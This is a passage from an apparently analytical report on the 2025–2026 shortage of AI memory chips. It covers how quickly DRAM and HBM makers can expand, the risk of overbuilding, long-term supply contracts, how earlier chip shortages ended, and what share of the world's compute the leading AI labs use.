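That figure is probably near the top of the plausible range, because Nvidia had secured more packaging than its rivals, and a lack of memory would have stopped some of the extra chips even if everyone had had enough packaging. C.C. Wei of TSMC gave a much larger figure in November 2025, when he put demand for the company's advanced chips at about three times what it could make. But that demand includes overlapping plans from competing customers, and Wei has said those plans can't all come true.

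Growth may have slowed further since 2024. The gap between chip generations before Rubin overlapped with the memory shortage, so either could have caused the slowdown. Sales from the quarters after July should help to separate the two explanations. If Rubin ships in large numbers and growth still stays below 2.5 times a year, that gap can no longer be the reason.

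## How quickly can chip and memory makers expand supply?

Memory makers can raise output only slightly within a few months and by perhaps 20 to 25 percent in a year. A new factory takes two to three years to open and longer to fill with machines. In response to a roughly fivefold rise in ordinary DRAM prices, makers moved up the opening of factories already under construction by only about three months. Large customers now guarantee part of the makers' future sales, which has encouraged more building, but most of the new capacity won't produce memory before 2028.

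### What makers can do in a quarter, a year or five years

| Time available | What makers can do | Plausible gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 3–12 months | Raise yields, change products less often, switch lines to scarcer products | A few percent for all DRAM, more for HBM |
| 1–2 years | Put new tools in existing clean rooms, move to denser processes | 20–25% a year, including normal growth |
| 3–5 years | Build new fabs | Perhaps 40% above the normal path |

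Memory makers can expand supply fastest by raising yields, the share of their output that works. If a maker raised the yield of twelve-layer HBM stacks from 78 to 89 percent, the same wafers would produce roughly 14 percent more HBM. Even a change that works at once adds no finished memory until the next quarter, because a chip takes about three months to make, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market*. Micron's newest DRAM process reached mature yields 50 percent faster than the previous one, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Once most chips work, however, raising yields further adds little supply.

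Switching production lines between products is also quick, but it reduces the supply of the product they used to make. In November 2025 Samsung announced that it would move some of its Korean flash production to DRAM, as Burch reported. By June 2026 Micron was telling investors that such moves were limiting the supply of flash.

Within a year or two, makers can add tools wherever they have clean-room space, the sealed halls with filtered air that house chip tools. Micron gained more of this space by buying a finished fab in Tongluo, Taiwan. Makers can also move to a denser process, which fits more bits on each wafer, but SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors in October that this method faces growing limits, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*, a Korean report on the call.

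New fabs take much longer to bring online than packaging lines, which can start running about a year after TSMC orders the equipment. TechInsights estimates that a new fab takes five years to go from concept to volume production. Building on an existing campus saves time. SK Hynix, for example, decided in April 2024 to build its M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, and planned to finish construction 19 months later, in November 2025.

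### How strongly does output respond to price?

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. In the quarter to May 2026, Micron's DRAM prices rose by a little over 60 percent, while the number of bits it shipped rose by a low single-digit percentage, according to *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. If shipments rose by 1 to 4 percent, the ratio of shipment growth to price growth is between 0.02 and 0.06.

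This measurement is imperfect because part of the price increase came from selling a more expensive mix of products, and Micron had started most of those wafers before it knew what they would sell for. Still, one would expect a number close to zero when every production line is already running.

Supply responds to price about as weakly over a full year. Micron expected the industry to ship 20 to 25 percent more DRAM bits in 2026. If we assume shipments would have grown by 15 percent anyway, the extra output is about 7 percent. The average price per bit rose by roughly 350 percent in the year to the third quarter, which again gives an elasticity of about 0.02. Counterpoint's figure for shipment growth is much lower, about 4 percent, and would imply that supply did not respond to the price increase.

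Over four years the response could be about ten times as strong. Suppose high prices raise annual output growth from 15 to 25 percent. After four years, output is 40 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If the price has settled at three times its old level, a rise of 200 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

Memory supply should respond much more to higher prices given more time. The number of clean rooms is fixed in the short run, so a higher price mostly makes existing output more profitable. In the long run, makers can build as many clean rooms as they like, and someone can profit by adding another fab as long as memory sells for far more than it costs to make.

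### The new memory fabs and their dates

| Project | Product | Announced opening | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix Yongin Y1, South Korea | DRAM | First clean room February 2027 | 3 months earlier |
| SK Hynix Yongin Y2 | DRAM and HBM | First clean room June 2029 | Approved in 2026 |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | Flash | First clean room December 2028 | Approved in 2026 |
| Micron Idaho 1 | DRAM | First wafers mid-2027 | Earlier |
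| Micron Idaho 2 | DRAM | First wafers late 2028 | – |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Sizable shipments mid-2027 | 3 months earlier |
| Micron Singapore | HBM packaging | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Micron Hiroshima, Japan | Advanced memory | Tools from second half of 2028 | On schedule |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek P4, second phase | DRAM and HBM | 2026–2027 | – |

Most of Micron's dates come from its June call, but the Hiroshima date comes from Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). In September 2025 Micron expected the first Idaho wafers sometime in 2027 (*MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*), and in December it moved the date up to mid-2027 (MarketBeat, 2025). Samsung is the largest DRAM maker, but its dates are the least certain. They come from *HBM Capacity Timeline*, an unsigned set of investor notes.

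Even very high prices can do little to speed up a project that has already started, as SK Hynix's site in Yongin shows. In July 2024, SK Hynix planned to break ground in March 2025 and finish the first fab in May 2027, according to Asia Business Daily. In February 2026, after prices had begun to soar, it moved the first clean room up to February 2027. Evertiq (2026) reported in August that this date had not changed.

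Schedules for projects that hadn't started moved up much more. SK Hynix now plans to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045. It is saving time by starting sooner, since construction hasn't become faster. The plans allow 23 months from breaking ground to the first clean room for Y1, 22 for M17 and 23 for Y2. Cleanroom Technology's *SK hynix approves $38bn investment in two new memory fabs* lists Y2 as starting in July 2027.

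A fab's opening date is a poor guide to how much memory it will add. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* that the first tools at SK Hynix's Y1 fab should be able to process about 20,000 wafers a month. That is about 1.5 percent of Samsung and SK Hynix's combined capacity in February 2026. Y1 will eventually have six clean rooms, but SK Hynix's spending on the buildings continues until the end of 2030, and its spending on Y2's buildings continues until October 2031.

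Kim gave no date for full output. SK Hynix will put up the buildings early, then open the clean rooms in stages and install tools as demand requires. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because the buildings take longest. With an empty clean room ready, the company can respond to a later price increase in perhaps a year instead of three. It can also leave the room empty if demand falls short, so announced floor space doesn't reliably predict future supply.

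### Machines, wafers and electricians

Micron has enough money to expand faster. In the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year it generated $44 billion in cash from operations, and it plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, according to 鲍's *美光电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Micron's September call. On its June call, Micron blamed the slow pace on long construction times, permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled tradespeople. Data center developers need many of the same workers, so the AI boom slows construction of the fabs meant to supply it.

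Advanced memory also needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and TSMC also needs them for its newest processes. Micron has signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML because Micron's next generation of DRAM will use more EUV. The machines also need a suitable building, and Micron is adding a second clean room at Tongluo that can hold them.

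To turn more DRAM wafers into HBM, memory makers also need the capacity to stack, package and test the chips. In July SK Hynix's board approved 7.09 trillion won ($4.8 billion) to speed up P&T7, a packaging and testing plant in Cheongju, according to *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion* (Wang, 2026). Nvidia and other buyers then have to qualify the product, which can take longer than building a line. Samsung's HBM3E was delayed by 18 months after it repeatedly failed Nvidia's tests, according to the investor notes on HBM capacity.

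The companies that make blank silicon wafers also worry about overbuilding. GlobalWafers runs the only plant in the United States that makes 300-millimeter wafers, and its chief executive had publicly set conditions for expanding it. Micron met them with $500 million in financing and a ten-year supply deal, as James (2026) reported in *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*. Micron was asking its own customers for the same kind of guarantee.

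### What could China's CXMT add?

CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is the most obvious source of memory outside the three biggest makers. A TechInsights newsletter calls it and the Chinese flash maker YMTC "definitely competitive threats". But according to CSIS, the big three make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. Even if CXMT doubled its output, world supply would therefore rise by less than 10 percent.

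Export controls also keep EUV machines out of China, which makes it harder for CXMT to adopt the densest processes, as its rivals have. IDC (2026), a market research firm, counts technology restrictions on Chinese producers among the main uncertainties about memory supply.

CXMT is most likely to help American AI companies indirectly. If phone and PC makers bought ordinary DRAM from CXMT, the big three memory makers could switch some of their wafers to HBM. They would get at most about half as much HBM as the DRAM they gave up, and they would still need the extra tools that HBM requires.

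Politics may prevent even this expansion in supply. Large technology firms, consumer electronics companies and legislators have asked the American government to help expand supply, including with Chinese-made chips, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which would lose sales to China's CXMT, warn that intervention could harm the market.

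### Why makers hesitate to build

A memory maker has to bear the cost of a fab even if demand disappears or prices collapse. The buildings for SK Hynix's Y1 fab will cost about 31 trillion won ($21.5 billion), excluding equipment. Micron's June 2026 results show $6.9 billion of depreciation and amortization in the nine months to May 2026, equal to more than a third of its cost of goods sold.

Makers have seen prices collapse recently. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity." The worry this time is that AI companies will cut their spending just as the new fabs open. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also names overcapacity as a risk of the present boom.

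Economists describe the underlying problem with the cobweb model, in which producers plan on today's price but their output arrives much later. Suppose that memory capacity is 100 and the price is 100. An AI boom then raises demand, so that

price = 500 − 2 × capacity

and the price jumps to 300. New capacity takes two years to arrive. Makers build until

capacity = 50 + (expected price ÷ 2)

If manufacturers expect the price to stay at 300, they order enough new capacity to bring the total to 200. When the new capacity arrives two years later, the price falls to 100, where it was before the boom. At that price, they would have wanted a total capacity of only 100. If they had expected a price of 200, they would have built up to 150, and the price would have matched their expectation.

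| Price makers expect | Capacity after two years | Price if demand holds | Price if a quarter of the added demand disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| 150 | 125 | 250 | 200 |

The last column shows why makers worry so much about a fall in AI demand. If demand fell, makers that had planned on today's price would get half of what they got before the boom, with twice the capacity to pay for. Expanding less also brings the industry more revenue if demand holds, with 125 × 250 = 31,250 at a capacity of 125, compared with 20,000 at a capacity of 200. But each maker would prefer to expand while its rivals wait, so this restraint could easily break down.

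Chipmakers with too much capacity stop ordering more and wait for demand to catch up, which usually takes a year or two because the market is growing, according to Bain (2023). Fabs last too long for the textbook cycle, in which producers respond to low prices by cutting output and prices shoot up again. Bain's estimate is based on ordinary chip cycles. A surplus built for AI could last longer if AI spending fell sharply, or disappear faster if AI demand kept growing as it has.

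Real makers also know about the cobweb and don't assume that today's price will last. Their spending looks more like the cautious rows of the table. In the nine months to May 2026, Micron's revenue tripled from a year earlier, while its spending on plants and equipment rose 92 percent. In June the company forecast capital expenditure of about $27 billion for the fiscal year, slightly less than analysts had expected, and S&P Global (2026) took this as a sign of disciplined pacing.

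### What long-term contracts and deposits change

Customers can make expansion less risky by committing to buy. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 long-term agreements. Those with automotive customers generally run for three years, and the others typically run for five, to the end of 2030. All are take-or-pay, so customers must pay even if they no longer want the memory. The largest agreements generally cap the price of existing products at second-quarter 2026 market prices. They also set a minimum price, at which Micron would still earn a higher gross margin than in the best quarter of any past cycle.

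In the cobweb example, suppose makers expand capacity to 200 but sell half of it under contract, at a minimum price of 150, before building. If a quarter of the added demand then disappears, the uncontracted half sells for 50. The average price is 100, the same as before the boom, whereas without contracts it would be 50.

By the end of September Micron had 26 such agreements, with guaranteed minimum sales of about $150 billion over a little more than four years, or about $35 billion a year. Micron's revenue was $54.2 billion in its latest quarter, so the guaranteed minimum covers only about a sixth of annual sales at that rate. That yearly minimum is still more than the $27 billion Micron expected to invest in fiscal 2026.

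The guarantee also depends on customers honoring it. Four very large companies had signed by June, and if AI spending collapsed and left them with too much memory, they would have a strong reason to renegotiate. Deposits offer some protection. Customers have committed $32 billion, most of it in cash that Micron will hold for years and return in the later part of the contracts. Micron already has plenty of cash, so the deposits probably matter more for discouraging customers from abandoning the contracts than as funding.

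According to Epoch AI, SK Hynix's customers have reportedly gone further and offered to pay for production lines and EUV machines. This would shift the risk of an idle fab from SK Hynix to the AI companies, which know their own plans better. But unless ASML also expanded production, there would be no more EUV machines overall, and the money would mostly move SK Hynix up the queue for them.

These commitments appear to have led Micron to invest more. In December 2025 it planned to invest about $20 billion in fiscal 2026. By September 2026 it planned about $25 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027 alone, with more in the second half, and its finance chief credited the clearer view of future demand that the contracts provide. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, so it can add little supply before 2028. Micron expects memory to be scarcer in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and says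 it can't see when supply will catch up. SK Hynix has likewise warned that even its faster schedule won't meet projected AI demand, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. Both companies benefit when customers expect shortages and sign long contracts, but the construction dates support their warnings for at least 2027.

Until the new fabs open, the contracts mainly determine who gets the existing memory. More than three-quarters of Micron's 2027 output already has a buyer. Companies without contracts will compete for what is left. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expects the imbalance between supply and demand to worsen in 2027 as makers sign more of these contracts.

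## How did earlier semiconductor shortages end?

Chip shortages caused by strong demand have typically lasted one and a half to two and a half years, and they ended as demand slowed. Shortages that began with a fire, flood or earthquake were usually shorter. A glut often followed a shortage, partly because worried buyers had ordered more than they needed. The current memory shortage will probably end too, but AI demand is growing so fast that past durations are a weak guide to when.

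| Shortage | Trigger | Price at its worst | Time until relief | Effect on finished goods | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 1988–1989 | Production limits, a difficult new chip, growing computer sales | 1.6 to 4.2 times, depending on the buyer | About 17 months | Late computers and lost sales, though the industry still grew | More of the new chips, slower computer demand |
| Chip resin, 1993 | Explosion at a Japanese factory | About 2 times for memory modules | 5 months for resin | Very small | Rivals' extra output, then the factory's restart |
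| DRAM, 1999 | Earthquake in Taiwan | About $25 a chip, against $10 weeks later | A few weeks | – | End of panic buying |
| Hard drives, 2011 | Floods in Thailand | 1.3 times | About 1 year for output, 2 for prices | Drive shipments down 29% in a quarter | Factories reopened |
| DRAM, 2016–2018 | Strong demand, after some power failures | At least 1.3 times | About 28 months | – | Weaker demand, growing stocks |
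| Chips in general, 2020–2023 | Pandemic | – | About 19 months for computer chips, longer for cars | 11 million cars not built in 2021 | Weaker demand, end of hoarding |

The starting dates are approximate, because prices often creep up for months before anyone speaks of a shortage.

### The memory shortage of 1988

The shortage of 1988 grew out of an earlier boom. In January 1984 DRAM was scarce, and chipmakers responded by building more fabs, according to *The Story Behind the High Price of DRAMs* (Garfinkel, 1988). American shipments of small computers had grown fivefold in three years, or about 70 percent a year. In 1985 they fell by 8 percent, which was enough to shrink the memory chip market by 60 percent, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996). The price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by the middle of 1985.

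All but two of the American companies that sold DRAM to other firms stopped making it. The American industry accused Japanese makers of dumping, or selling below cost, and in September 1986 the two governments agreed to set minimum prices to prevent it. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no direct control over prices, so it pressed companies to produce less. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut in production.

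Computer sales then picked up while makers were holding output down. The makers were also converting their lines from 256-kilobit chips to one-megabit chips, which proved much harder to make. *Out Of Memory Error* (Smith, 2016) quotes a journalist of the time who wrote that the converted lines stood largely idle. Makers had given up capacity for the old chip and were getting few of the new ones. Something similar happens today when a company converts DRAM lines to HBM and many of the stacks fail.

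Prices rose more for some buyers than for others. Irwin puts the price of a 256-kilobit chip at about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988. In magazine advertisements, the same chip's price rose from $2.95 to $12.45 during 1988 and stayed there for nearly a year. Long-term contract prices in Japan barely changed.

Computer makers delivered machines late and lost sales, according to *Semiconductor User Information Service Newsletters 1988-1989* (1989), by the market research firm Dataquest. Hewlett-Packard held back a new portable computer. Nintendo delayed the American release of a Zelda game because memory makers had switched from SRAM, which its cartridges used, to the more profitable DRAM. Yet in July 1988 the computer industry grew for the nineteenth month in a row. As with AI chips in 2026, the industry grew quickly and would probably have grown faster with more memory.

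Advertised prices dropped in June 1989. Japanese companies had upgraded or expanded 13 existing fabs in 1988, compared with about three a year from 1984 to 1987, while they kept opening about 12 new ones a year. They therefore responded to high prices mostly by adding capacity in existing buildings. Dataquest believed that Japanese companies left fabs partly empty during slumps so that they could fill them quickly in the next boom. SK Hynix now has a similar plan for its clean rooms. High prices also helped Samsung and two other Korean companies enter the market.

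Demand was also weakening. *Computer demand slows in U.S* (The Press, 1989) reported in April that customers were putting off purchases because they were confused about technical standards. By late 1991, memory was abundant and lead times averaged about eight weeks, according to Dataquest (1991).

In June 1989, the month advertised prices dropped, several American companies backed U.S. Memories, a joint venture to make DRAM in the United States, and promised to buy part of its output. The venture collapsed in January 1990, when other large buyers such as Apple and Sun Microsystems refused to commit to future purchases. This is a bad sign for plans to expand supply that rely on commitments customers have not yet made. Micron's current take-or-pay contracts are stronger because customers have already signed them.

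### Fires, floods and an earthquake

On July 4, 1993, an explosion shut down a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made more than half of the resin used in plastic chip housings. Tech Monitor reported that the price of a one-megabyte memory module rose from $33 to between $65 and $72 within days. It called the increase panic, since rival resin makers were running well below capacity and chipmakers had resin in stock.

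Some chipmakers did produce less. Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech's Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage* reports that the chip-testing company's revenue fell by 5 percent because its customers couldn't make their normal volumes. But Sumitomo had restarted production by December, and other resin makers raised their output, according to Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

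Memory remained scarce after the resin supply recovered. An analyst's account in StorageNewsletter suggests the explosion worsened a shortage that was already developing. Chipmakers spent the first half of the 1990s building fabs, then the computer market weakened. The price of a 16-megabit chip fell from $70 to $7 in about a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop*.

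The DRAM shortage that followed Taiwan's earthquake of September 1999 was driven mostly by fear. DRAM sold for nearly $20 a chip in the first week of October, about 20 percent below its September peak, and for around $10 by the end of the month. The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999) reported that buyers were left with excess stock.

Thailand's floods of October 2011 did far more physical damage. They stopped about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives, according to CDRinfo's *HDD Prices Remain High Despite Industry Recovery From Flood* (2012). *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012) reported that drive shipments fell 29 percent in the fourth quarter and the average price rose from $51 to $66. Without drives, PC makers needed fewer other parts. Intel said they were buying fewer processors, and the research firm IDC warned that PC shipments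 could drop by as much as 20 percent in early 2012, according to TWICE (2011).

Analysts expected drive production to recover fully within a year of the floods. Prices took about two years to return to their old level, according to Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012) attributes the high prices to mergers among the drive makers, which left fewer companies to compete on price. Judged by prices alone, the shortage would have seemed twice as long as it was.

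The size of a price jump is also a poor guide to how much supply an accident destroyed. In 2013 a fire hit an SK Hynix plant in Wuxi, China, that made more than 10 percent of the world's DRAM wafers, and spot prices rose by about 20 percent, according to Evertiq (2013). Memory prices doubled after the 1993 explosion, although it destroyed no chip factory.

### The boom of 2016–2018 and the missing cars

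Memory prices hit a record low in June 2016 and were about 30 percent higher by November. Smith attributes part of this rise to an explosion at a power station in China and a power failure in Korea, which made buyers nervous. The boom that followed came mainly from demand, and contract prices didn't start falling until the fourth quarter of 2018.

DRAM contract prices fell by nearly 30 percent in the first quarter of 2019, the sharpest quarterly drop since 2011, and most suppliers held about six weeks of unsold stock. I-Connect007's *Q1 DRAM Contract Prices Witness Sharpest Decline Since 2011* (2019) adds that Intel was short of low-end processors, so PC makers couldn't use up their memory. The processor shortage had helped to end the memory shortage, much as the lack of GPUs reduced Chinese memory orders in 2026.

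The chip shortage that began in 2020 is the clearest case of lost output. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper that uses the shortage as evidence of how slowly chip supply grows, puts the loss at about 11 million vehicles in 2021, worth $210 billion. That is roughly $19,000 a vehicle, a plausible average wholesale price. Carmakers built about 80 million vehicles that year, so they lost around one in eight of the vehicles they would otherwise have built.

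Carmakers did not make up the loss in the next two years. World production was still below its 2019 level in 2022 and only just returned to it in 2023, at a little over 90 million. Manufacturers would have had to build well above that level to replace the missing cars. They had the factories to do so, but many people who couldn't buy a car in 2021 had presumably kept an old one or bought a used one.

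The paper calls supplying carmakers relatively easy, because cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips and don't need the most advanced ones. But carmakers were in a worse position than AI companies are now in one respect, because chipmakers earn little on the older chips that cars use and had little reason to build new production lines for them. AI companies, by contrast, are the chipmakers' most profitable customers.

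The computer chip shortage ended sooner than many people expected. Intel's chief executive had predicted that it would last into 2024. But *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) cites a July 2022 Reuters article that compared chip buying to the hoarding of toilet paper and reported that the shortage was turning into a glut. Memory makers' huge unsold stocks in early 2023 were part of that glut.

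### How shortages inflate orders

In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose buyers need 100 chips a month, but the maker has only 80 and shares them out in proportion to orders. Everyone gets 80 percent of what they order, so a small company that needs 8 chips can order 10 and get about 8. If every buyer does this, orders rise to 125 and each buyer receives only 64 percent. They then have to order still more to stay ahead of one another. Orders keep growing, although buyers still need only 100 chips a month. Once supply reaches 100, buyers cancel their excess orders.

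This is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in how much customers use become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described the effect in a 1997 study. Later work cites the study, including *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a tool for simulating supply chains.

Stockpiling has a similar effect even when every order is genuine. Suppose buyers raise their stocks from four weeks of use to eight over half a year. Their orders are then about 15 percent above their use. If they reduce stocks to four weeks again over the next half-year, their orders drop to about 15 percent below their use. Chipmakers see demand fall by about a quarter, although customers use as many chips as before.

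Dataquest's monthly surveys of purchasing managers recorded some of this in 1989. In April, computer makers had a 40.8-day supply of chips, against a target of 26.2 days. Using up that surplus over three months would have meant ordering about 16 percent fewer chips than they used. In May they were still 7.3 days above target, but only 1.3 days above it excluding DRAM and chips in unfinished products. So most of the May surplus was either DRAM, the scarce part, or chips in half-built machines, some of which were probably waiting for memory.

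The trade group for American chipmakers suspected the same behavior in 1993, with worries about resin inflating the summer's orders. In July, the month of the resin explosion, its members received $112 of new orders for every $100 of chips they shipped. By October that had fallen to $100.

Double ordering is harder to detect during a shortage because sellers can't tell real orders from false ones. TSMC's checks on data centers and Micron's contracts and deposits discourage false orders, but they don't stop customers from buying chips to stockpile. Memory makers' low inventories in 2026 don't show how much memory their customers are storing.

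### Which patterns hold up?

Supply recovered faster after accidents than in booms. Resin supply took five months to recover and drive supply about a year, while the three shortages in the table that involved strong demand lasted 17, 19 and 28 months. But an accident can happen during a boom, as in 1993, and then repairing the factory doesn't end the shortage.

The memory booms of 1984, the early 1990s, 2016–2018 and 2020–2022 ended in gluts. The 1988 shortage didn't end in the same sort of crash. Dataquest expected prices to fall more slowly than in earlier cycles because of "a seemingly concerted supplier strategy". Irwin also describes evidence that the trade agreement had helped Japanese makers to coordinate, and American prices stayed well above the official minimums after 1989. Hard drive prices also fell slowly after the makers merged. There are only three large DRAM makers today,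 so AI companies may be able to get enough memory before it becomes cheap.

In each of the demand-led cases, new supply arrived at about the time demand weakened, so it is hard to tell how much either would have done alone. The events of 2008 show how much demand matters when supply is already ample. From January to August, DRAM prices fell 4 percent a quarter. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September, they fell 40 percent a quarter, according to Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008*, even though no wave of new fabs opened that month.

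The six cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. People write about the shortages that did damage, so the record leaves out many that passed quickly. The table also omits some large shortages, including those of 1980 and 1984, which Tech Monitor compared with the 1988 shortage that year. The cases are not independent either. The 1984 shortage led to the 1985 glut, which drove American makers out of the market and so contributed to the 1988 shortage.

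### Is AI different?

The best reason to doubt that earlier shortages are a good guide is how fast AI is growing. If the number of AI chips buyers want keeps growing by 60 percent a year, it will more than triple in the about two and a half years it takes to open a new memory fab. A market growing by 20 percent a year would grow by about 58 percent in that time. New fabs that would have ended an ordinary shortage could therefore still leave AI companies short.

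Fast growth would also shorten a glut. If demand grows steadily, it absorbs a surplus in

months = 12 × ln(1 + s) / ln g

where s is the surplus as a share of demand and g is the factor by which demand grows in a year. A surplus of 50 percent lasts more than four years if demand grows by 10 percent a year, but only about ten months if it grows 1.6 times a year.

Both calculations assume that growth continues, but it can stop suddenly. In the early 1980s, computer shipments grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, roughly as fast as the number of AI chips is growing now. In 1985 they fell by 8 percent, which left them 46 percent below the level that another year of growth at the earlier rate would have produced. Chipmakers had built for that growth, so a small decline produced a very large surplus. A pause of about a year in the growth of AI spending would be enough to cause a memory glut if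 it came while the new fabs were opening.

AI companies also care less about the price of memory than most earlier buyers did, but the difference is shrinking. According to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, the economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that higher chip prices after the 1986 agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 computer, or about 17 percent. For Nvidia's B200, the equivalent increase is about 9 percent if memory prices double, and up to 17 percent at the HBM4 prices expected for 2027. Buyers who can absorb such increases keep ordering for longer, which prolongs the shortage, whereas in 1988 many people who wanted memory waited for prices to fall.

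The difficulty of making HBM is a weaker reason to expect this shortage to differ from earlier ones. The one-megabit chips of 1988 were also much harder to make than manufacturers had expected, and they took production lines away from an older product that customers still needed. Manufacturers learned to produce them in volume within a year or two. Unlike those chips, HBM will use more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM even after yields improve.

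People have often thought that a memory shortage or price rise marked a lasting change rather than part of a cycle. In early 1989, buyers told Dataquest that getting DRAM would be their main problem "of 1989 and beyond", but memory was abundant less than three years later. Tech Monitor reported that traders wondered whether a long-term change had begun when DRAM prices jumped in early 1997 after Samsung cut production. The year ended with a large oversupply, according to Dataquest (1998). Smith made the opposite mistake in November 2016, judging that a shortage like that of 1988 was unlikely ever to happen again just as prices began a two-year rise.

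Not all such predictions failed. In the autumn of 1988, Garfinkel wrote that the shortage wouldn't ease before the middle of 1989, which was almost exactly right. In the present shortage, people who expected a quick return to normal have been wrong so far. In February 2026, the share prices of companies that buy memory implied that supply would recover within one or two quarters, according to Burch. Contract prices were still rising in the fourth quarter. A memory maker's claim that this cycle is different deserves suspicion, but so does a forecast based only on the fact that earlier cycles ended.

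The current shortage of ordinary DRAM was about 14 months old in December 2026, counting from October 2025. If it lasted as long as the demand-led shortages in the table, prices would start falling between March 2027 and February 2028. TrendForce's base case is that they will fall from the first quarter of 2028, at the late end of that range. HBM will probably stay scarce for longer.

The advanced packaging shortage is a more recent and less reassuring precedent. It eased in 2025 without any drop in AI demand, but had returned by mid-2026.

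## Which AI developers go short, and how do they cope?

A worldwide chip shortage need not slow the leading AI developers, because they can take a larger share of what the industry makes. The five best-resourced developers used roughly 38 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total. Most of the shortage falls on smaller developers and on makers of phones and PCs. But the leaders still ran short of compute for serving customers in 2026. They limited usage and rely on techniques that get more answers from the same memory.

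### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave a figure for each lab, covering research, training and serving on owned and rented chips.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world |
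|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38% |

The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, and a one-quarter delay between sale and use leaves 16 million. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five labs would have had 51 percent of them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks, which supports the shorter delay. But Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, so the delay could be longer than the installation time.

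OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed its data center power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. To estimate the number of chips from power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. Power tripled each year and compute roughly quadrupled, since newer chips do more computation per watt.

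A second method estimates OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It gives almost the same result for the end of 2025 but about 30 percent more compute for the end of 2024. This implies that OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, slightly faster than the world's stock, which tripled. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more, because a year's spending only roughly indicates how many chips a company had at the end of that year.

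The estimate for Anthropic depends on an OpenAI memo to its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic rents many cheaper Amazon and Google chips, and it may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which separately supports a total above one million.

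OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The two labs therefore expand by renting chips from companies that also want them for their own use.

### How long can the leaders outgrow the world?

Epoch AI's May article works through a simple example. Suppose that the top two labs have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

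share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln (4/3)) and reaches 84 percent after five. Until then, the two labs can grow faster than the industry that supplies them.

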